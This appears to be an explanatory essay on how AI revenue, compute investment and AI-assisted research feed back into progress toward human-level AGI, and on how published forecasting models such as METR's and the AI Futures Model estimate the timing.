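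The slowdown had not begun in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI's computing power could also grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if the company took a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Taking all of it would have increased OpenAI's share only seven- to tenfold and required outbidding every other user.

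## How sales of weak but general AI pay for stronger AI

An AI company that wants a bigger share of the world's chips gets much of the money to buy them by selling the models it already has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power leads to better AI. Sales can therefore make human-level AGI arrive sooner even if AI doesn't help researchers.

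### Why breadth pays

An improvement to a general model is worth money to programmers, lawyers and call centres at the same time. Few people would pay more for a stronger chess program, because only chess players have much use for one and most of them already lose to a cheap one. IBM won $700,000 when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then retired the machine.

A general model earns little until it is good enough at some task. GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks, yet OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly only $28 million. In 2023, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on sale, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $1 billion.

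A narrow system can also earn a lot if the market for its one job is big enough. Meta uses many of its AI chips to choose which posts and adverts people see, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even the recent boom in sales of general models came largely from one use, programming. According to You and Bye, growth could soon slow unless models pass another threshold, such as carrying out large projects or automating office work more widely. A general model would help then, because a company could enter new markets without building a new system for each.

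### Growth in sales and computing power

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 50-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times in a year |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.6 times in a year |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5 times in under eight months |

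These figures are rough because Epoch AI collects them from company statements and press reports. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI includes only its own share. Growth may have slowed a little during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

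Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and is the best evidence that weak but general AI led to investment that wouldn't otherwise have happened. More money doesn't immediately produce more chips, though. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the money went to higher prices for the same computing power.

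### What sales cover and what investors cover

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so its sales could probably cover its computing bill, though not necessarily all its costs. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 was $50 billion, more than its annualised revenue of a little over $40 billion in August, so it probably needed investors' money to pay for computing alone.

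Much of this computing power serves customers instead of training stronger models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how AI companies' computing costs rise as they win more customers. Sales help pay for the next model only if they bring in more than it costs to run the current one.

The companies that build the data centres depend much more on future sales. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest a total of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Customers were spending less than $200 billion a year on generative AI. The four companies don't have to earn the money back in one year, because the buildings and chips last for years and they also use the data centres for other business, but they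 are clearly building for sales they haven't made yet.

They used to pay for this out of the cash their businesses generated, but that is getting harder. Investment by the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing only about 23%, according to Epoch AI findings reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). The five companies are turning to loans, new shares and leases, according to FactSet (2026). By October they had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.

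Lenders also took a risk on Anthropic before it earned much. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for chips and data centres that Anthropic will rent. Anthropic announced the project in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the money before its sales took off. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

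Epoch AI concludes that a lack of capital is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power, but The Information says capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Anthropic's loans are good evidence that a leading company with rich suppliers can borrow a lot, but weaker evidence that other companies can.

If investors came to expect less revenue, new loans would get more expensive or stop, and companies would cancel projects they hadn't started. This could happen even while AI was improving and sales were growing, if sales grew more slowly than investors had expected. Existing chips would stay in use, probably at lower rents, so computing power would grow more slowly rather than shrink. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease or have the chips sold, but used chips would sell for little in a slump. Lower investment would then slow AI's improvement, which would give investors another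 reason to expect less revenue.

Sales are a steadier source of money. You and Bye think that even if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people started using them.

### How the loops add up

The feedback loop through sales operates alongside the one in which AI speeds up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both. In the model, AI helps with research in several sectors, including software and chip design, and progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. AI also raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and more chips. Growth keeps accelerating if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if none would be enough alone.

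A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose AI gets 10% better. Faster research then improves it by another 6%, and extra sales pay for chips that improve it by another 5%. Each later gain leads to further gains in the same proportions.

| Loops at work | 1st gain | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 10% | 6% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Sales only | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
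| Both | 10% | 11% | 12.1% | 13.3% | 14.6% |

If the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loop through sales has a strength of 0.5, the gains from either loop alone shrink over time. Together the loops add up to 1.1, so each gain is larger than the last. The 0.6 matches the higher estimate of the research loop's current strength, but the 0.5 is made up because nobody has measured the loop through sales. To measure it, someone would first have to estimate five more quantities that Cunningham and colleagues list, such as how much economic output rises when AI improves.

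Davidson and colleagues give estimates from their model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers. If AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished less in chip research. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

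Such low thresholds depend on the generous assumption that the tasks people still do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. The six-year simulation isn't much of a guide to the wait for human-level AGI, because it starts with AI already doing all software research. The more useful result for weak AI is that its research loop may not need to be strong enough to sustain itself.

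### Why money works more slowly than software

A company can copy a better algorithm to all its chips almost at once, but it has to wait for new chips and buildings. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chip plants take longer. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

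Data centres also need power, and sites with permits and a large grid connection are much harder to find than empty land. Anthropic's project therefore uses five sites that already had much of this in place, so that all of them can be built at once. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Local objections could add to the delays, although a company can often build elsewhere.

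These delays can matter more than whether the loops sustain themselves, because a loop can be strong enough to accelerate forever but too slow to shorten a ten-year wait by much. If gains through research take half a year in the example above and gains through sales take two years, the gains shrink to about 2% before money from the first one has any effect, and it takes more than ten years for a gain to exceed the original 10%. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out earlier investment, and chips that companies ordered a year or two ago are arriving now.

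Forethought estimates that once AI has automated research, the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself is about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which requires new factories.

Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than the one through research. AI is still a small part of that economy. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about a thousandth of the world's output, according to You and Bye. Epoch AI reports that investment in data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP by early 2026, but that measures spending on AI, not the economy's gains from it. The loop can still work through one company's revenue without much effect on GDP, but not indefinitely.

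### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If this investment kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 5%, it would reach 10% of output in just under five years and 25% in just under seven. The world now invests about 25% of its output in everything combined, including houses, roads and factories.

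You and Bye make a similar calculation for revenue. If the leading AI companies' sales tripled every year, they would match the size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't expect this, and conclude that either growth will slow before then or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. Human-level AGI might reshape it by making it grow much faster, so this limit on sales matters most if AGI takes longer to arrive.

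Leading companies can put off the slowdown by taking chips from other users, but not for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even allowing for better chips.

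Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Suppose each year's added computing power has been 2.5 times the previous year's, and investment then stops growing. The computing power that the same money buys grows by about 30% a year, so if no chips wore out, total computing power would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the growth rate of AI's time horizon is proportional to that of computing power. If so, progress would slow to about 60% of its old pace in the first year and about 40% in the third.

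Money from sales and investors makes human-level AGI more likely to arrive while spending is still growing quickly. If it hasn't arrived by the time spending levels off, the remaining work will take longer than the recent pace suggests.

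## Whether faster research would supply the abilities still missing

More money, more chips and AI's own help all speed up the kind of research that AI companies already do. They bring human-level AGI closer only if that kind of research leads there. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that it probably doesn't. Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas that evolution found through an enormously rich search, and that people have found few of them. Benson-Tilsen uses AGI to mean a system that can come up with ideas of its own, as people do, and gives less than a 4% chance that AI companies' current work will lead to one by 2030.

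The argument also weakens the evidence from broad but weak AI. When a language model does something unexpectedly impressive, we should conclude that the model is more general than we thought and, according to Benson-Tilsen, that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought. Demski, for example, had expected a machine that talks this fluently to understand much more than language models do.

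Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the search for the missing ideas, but doubts it will make the search much more than twice as fast. Most researchers never have an idea this big, and those who do usually need deep knowledge and a long struggle. Suppose that, without AI's help, ordinary improvements would take five more years and finding the missing ideas would take twenty. If AI makes the ordinary work ten times faster and the search for ideas twice as fast, the ordinary work will take six months, but AGI will still take ten years.

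Demski replies that AI companies have changed their methods before when the old ones reached a limit. A model that only imitates human writing can't get much better than that writing. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which let models improve up to the limit of what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model can go beyond what any person could write or judge.

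Someone at the debate compared fixing AI's shortcomings to whack-a-mole, because a new one appears whenever researchers fix an old one. Demski thinks researchers can keep trying, since a failed attempt to improve AI wastes only time and money. AI also doesn't need to be free of shortcomings before it can help fix them. How well this works depends on which shortcomings remain, and critics most often name four.

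### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better over months by making mistakes and remembering them. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, and the only new information it can use after that is in the current session or in saved notes. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of continual learning a "huge bottleneck". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested otherwise.

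Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. One of the main obstacles is that new learning tends to overwrite old, but Sutton considers this "totally curable" with an algorithm they already have. The two have founded a company to build such agents, so they have an incentive to be optimistic.

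GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 had. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how this weakness affected AI agents trying to write research papers. As a project went on, the agents forgot settings they had chosen and repeated work. When writing up, they relied on recent files and forgot the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments. Keeping logs helped until the logs became long.

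Those agents used models from mid-2025, and newer ones can learn a lot within a session. Demski expects longer sessions and better reasoning to make up for much of what a model can't learn permanently. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games partly support this. Astra did very well when it kept its earlier reasoning but much worse when it had only its own notes, and a month of office work produces far more to remember than a puzzle game does.

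Poor long-term memory may not stop AI from speeding up research. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* points out that the human researchers working with the AI have enough long-term memory to improve the AI. An AI that retains nothing from one day to the next could therefore still help people build one with long-term memory.

### Learning from few examples

Language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Benson-Tilsen thinks this shows that the models learn differently from people. A person who knew everything a language model knows could do many things that the model can't.

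Demski used to think that the design of language models made them inefficient learners. The BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from, changed Demski's mind. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that the teams had small budgets, and that a large company might reach the level of GPT-4 or higher on the same amount of text.

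Nobody has shown that such a company could. The challenge shows that a model can learn fluent language from about as much text as a human encounters, but not that it can learn a profession that way, since GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds. But bigger models tend to learn more from each example, which suggests the gap will narrow as models grow.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence about how quickly a trained model can learn something new. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. Unless that result comes mainly from prompt optimization, Astra can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world about as efficiently as people can. Counting actions is a fairer comparison than counting all the text a model was trained on, because people also bring years of experience to such a game.

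### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen considers the inability to form concepts the decisive gap. Children work out largely for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it, whereas language models get most of their concepts from people who have already formed them and written about them. A system that can't form concepts may do a huge number of existing tasks and still be unable to do creative science.

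Demski thinks models can do this a little, and cites an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the inputs and outputs of a function called f without telling it what f was. The model could sometimes write the code for f. Benson-Tilsen replies that the model already had all the pieces and only learned to attach a name to them. Demski worries that this way of arguing can be used to dismiss any success, because "creativity" comes to mean whatever AI hasn't done yet.

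The two agree that much depends on whether training can teach a model how people make discoveries. Benson-Tilsen doubts it, because researchers publish their results and leave out most of the false starts and discarded ideas. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians whom Trehan and Chopra quote, noticed a similar problem when they used GPT-5 Pro on open problems. Its answers overstated the chance that existing methods would work, and they point out that mathematical papers rarely explain why an obvious approach fails.

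Reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own failures. Demski expects that a model trained on harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions to keep improving. In 2025, Demski still found that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. A year later, an OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, so at least that weakness was not permanent.

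Proving a theorem doesn't necessarily require a new concept. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction outside mathematics, between automating the steps of research and discovering new concepts, and finds that most systems still depend on people for their goals, data and tools. Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. That is a good reason to think AI can do a lot of valuable research without this ability, but not a good reason to think AI will soon acquire it.

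### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers call this ability research taste. It includes choosing a problem, deciding which experiment to run next and knowing when to give up. Anthropic tested the second of these on its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

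Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and in those cases the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Combining the two results shows how much the selection matters. Suppose 10% of researchers' decisions are detours and the rest are strong. The model would then make the better suggestion in 24% of cases (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Detours would have to make up 68% of all decisions for that figure to reach 50%. This calculation understates the model's ability a little, because a strong step is hard to improve on and a suggestion that isn't better may be just as good.

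The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But the judge was also a Claude model and may have rated suggestions like its own more highly.

Other tests show models improving quickly when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI wrote all the code so programming skill wouldn't affect the result. A model that matched an expert's score with half the computing power for experiments counted as having twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

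At the new rate, a given supply of chips for experiments could do 16 times as much after a year, compared with 1.8 times at the old rate. The interval around the new rate runs from about 5 to 130 times. Even the low end would greatly ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu had pointed out that a one-off saving wouldn't remove that limit, but this saving would keep growing.

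Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

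AI does much worse when it has to come up with the research idea. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in human papers. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models weren't finding good ideas that people had missed. The models often found the topics and methods that people were working on, but rarely a concrete approach that was likely to succeed.

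Running more copies doesn't seem to fix this. *rTaste* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents read a new paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. On average, a team of agents proposed no better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

Training might do more to improve AI's research judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on the results of past research were better than the leading models at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. AI can therefore learn at least some research judgement from recorded results. However, predicting which of two given ideas will do better is easier than coming up with an idea better than both.

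Anthropic argues that AI would greatly speed up research even if it never developed good taste, because setting the direction takes only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and AI does the rest instantly, the strict formula for partial automation gives a 20-fold speed-up. Anthropic adds that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Benson-Tilsen could accept all of this and still expect a long wait, because human-level AGI may depend on those rare ideas.

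### If only some abilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI research could keep accelerating without bringing human-level AGI much closer. Their model divides AI's ability into a narrow part, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad part, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only the narrow part feeds back into research. This feedback can therefore sustain itself no matter how slowly broad ability improves.

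For broad ability to accelerate as well, gains in algorithmic efficiency have to keep improving it. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 20% faster, but also reduces by 30% the amount that each further gain adds to broad ability. With each doubling, the growth rate of broad ability is then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so it keeps falling even as algorithms improve faster. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if existing methods are enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but a shortage of data holds it back in other practical work.

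They admit that the division is too sharp. Faster progress on easily checked tasks would also include much of programming and mathematics, and could eventually spread to harder tasks. METR's November tests fit the division fairly well, since some abilities were improving exponentially while the models' designs for new evaluations were still useless.

Progress in the narrow part can also stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A is:

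1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The table starts with each process costing 50 units.

| Improvement in the second process | Cost of the first | Cost of the second | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Gain from improving the second by another 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

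The first doubling of the second process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by a third. Going from a tenfold improvement to a hundredfold one raises overall efficiency by only 9%, and no improvement in the second process can more than double it. Someone who saw only the first rows might mistake a short burst of progress for the start of an intelligence explosion. Progress speeds up again if AI learns to improve the first process too.

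Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the missing ideas are probably more like new architectures.

### Patel's change of view

Patel's position has changed more than most. In 2025 Patel thought that the lack of continual learning would delay AGI, and early in 2026 still expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. By November, Patel expected automated research to supply the missing abilities within a few years. The argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and a follow-up discussion goes roughly like this:

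1. AI improves fastest on well-defined problems with checkable answers.
2. AI research contains many such problems, so AI will match the best AI researchers while it is still bad at many ordinary jobs.
3. Automated research will then fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
4. The resulting models will be general in the way that people are, including in how they learn.

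The second step relies on a difference between AI research and mathematics. A machine that settles thousands of random conjectures gives mathematicians only part of what they want, because they mainly want to understand something. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use it without a theory of why it works. Patel also reports a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. If Douglas is right, even a very important idea can come from persistently recombining known parts, which AI is good at. This directly challenges Benson-Tilsen's picture of rare ideas that take a genius years to find.

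Patel then answered objections from readers. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as a video editor. The argument requires AI to excel only at AI research, so AI's failures in other jobs don't refute it.

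Another reader, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that better learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the task they were developed for. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

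Wu also doubted that AI could produce the necessary data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more. AI researchers do this work, rather than experts in law or medicine, so Patel expects AI to take it over too. This addresses part of the worry that automated research would speed up only algorithms. It is less convincing for skills that people seldom write down, because filtering can't recover information that was never in the data.

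The fourth step is the weakest. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the models got much better at mathematics but no better at long-term memory storage. Compressing several more years of similar progress into one could leave the same gap. Patel's argument works best if AI researchers deliberately target the missing abilities and can find solutions by trying many things and measuring the results.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of the second step but not the fourth. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make models "dramatically different in nature". He also thinks good ideas will become more valuable as AI makes them easier to carry out. This partly supports Patel's conclusion, because a human researcher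 with an unusual idea about continual learning could then test it without a large team of engineers.

### What would tell the views apart

Some impressive results would fit both views. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. So winning at games wouldn't show which view is right, especially if developers had trained the AI on similar games. A more informative test would compare how many hours of play an AI and a person need to master a game released after the AI's training.

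A similar test could measure learning on the job. Researchers could give successive models the same unfamiliar job for a month and measure how much each improves between the first week and the last. If Patel is right, this gain will grow quickly as AI speeds up AI research, even though mathematics and programming improved first. If Benson-Tilsen is right, or if the narrow acceleration described by Cunningham and colleagues is under way, models will keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming, while the gain over the month will hardly change from one model to the next.

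METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled. If that acceleration carries over to the missing abilities, they should have started to improve faster too. A model that still scores zero for long-term memory after another year or two at the doubled pace would be strong evidence for the sceptics. Computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate much beyond 2030, and if nothing extraordinary has happened by then, Demski would count that as evidence against the whole approach.

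## How far the feedback shortens published forecasts

Those tests could take years, but several forecasters have already built models in which AI's help with research grows as AI improves. Running such a model again with that help held constant would show how much the feedback shortens the forecast. Forecasters rarely publish this second run, but two recent models include enough detail to estimate the difference, which is between five months and two years.

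Tom Davidson's 2023 model is now mostly of historical interest. It gave a median of 2.9 years between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If Davidson's period began then, its median end date is mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to early 2039. That start date matches his threshold only loosely, because his 20% covered all cognitive work, and leading a task under supervision isn't the same as being able to do it readily.

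### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, uses three milestones before superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
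- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The last of these comes closest to human-level AGI but is stricter, because human-level AGI only has to match skilled people. The model works roughly like this:

1. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.
2. It projects the growth of computing power and human research labour.
3. As AI improves, it automates more coding. This adds to research labour, so algorithms improve faster.
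4. After the Automated Coder, AI's growing research taste speeds up progress further.

The first step is the hardest to forecast. The model originally relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether each doubling is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing only the assumption about doublings could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

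In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore preferred to use coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and extrapolate the result until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. For example, an uplift of 3 gives a value of 2. If that value doubles every six months, it reaches 16 after a year and a half, which is an uplift of 17. This method avoids the puzzle about horizons, but it needs a good measurement of today's uplift, and the available measurements disagree widely.

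### METR's simpler model

METR's own model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It leaves out research taste and assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research. Its central equation extends the one for returns to research:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do half of the research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power matter, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

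The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67, depending on how easily gains in ability turn into automation. METR assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and that efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. It also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold and human labour doubles each year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly.

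In METR's model, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is in the second half of 2032. That date changes most if the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than METR assumes, or if research is harder to automate. METR thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That's a strong claim to base on a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up and uses educated guesses as inputs. Past data can't test the model, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

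### What the feedback adds

METR doesn't give a version of its model without feedback, but the equations can be run without it. The next table compares the model's date for 99% automation with the date if AI's help with research stayed at its January 2026 level. Unless the first column lists a different value, each input is at the middle of METR's range, so the dates differ slightly from METR's median.

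| Assumption | AI's help stops growing | AI's help keeps growing | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of every range | Late 2033 | Early 2033 | 9 months |
| Automation comes as easily as METR's range allows | Spring 2029 | Late 2028 | 5 months |
| Automation comes as slowly as METR's range allows | Early 2039 | Early 2038 | 11 months |
| Labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 | Late 2034 | Late 2032 | 2 years |

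Varying how easy automation is moves the forecast date by about ten years but barely changes the time the feedback saves. The time saved depends much more on how much extra labour speeds up research. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation gives each remaining task 62.5 times as much human labour. This multiplies research output by 2.4 with METR's middle weight for labour and by 7.7 with Greenblatt's.

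METR found that the weight of labour has little effect on the forecast date, which fits the table, where early 2033 and late 2032 are only a few months apart. A larger weight makes AI's help count for more and the growth in chips count for less, and these effects nearly cancel out. Two forecasters could therefore agree on a date but disagree about whether AI's help brings it forward by nine months or two years.

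Anthropic's recent acceleration gives some reason to prefer the larger weight on labour. At METR's middle weight, a twelvefold gain in labour would make methods improve only 1.7 times as fast, so if AI's labour caused most of the acceleration, labour must matter a good deal. The smaller weight is easier to defend if extra chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project's figures suggest a similar reduction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, first extended the recent rise in AI's research taste without further acceleration. This simple version predicts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty. The full model, which includes further automation, has a median of February 2027, five to seven months earlier. It also usually starts from a higher level of research taste, so further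 automation probably accounts for only part of that difference.

### Double counting

A forecast that extends the recent pace of progress already includes whatever help AI was giving researchers when that pace was measured. If the forecaster then brings the date forward because AI speeds up research, the forecast counts some of that help twice.

In the simple version of the AI Futures forecast, the middle of the range is about nine months after publication in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Without that help, the same progress would take about 15 months, which moves the date to February 2028. On these figures, the hidden contribution from AI's present level of help is about six months, and the growth in that help saves roughly another six. The same speedup would save more time in a forecast that put human-level AGI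 much later.

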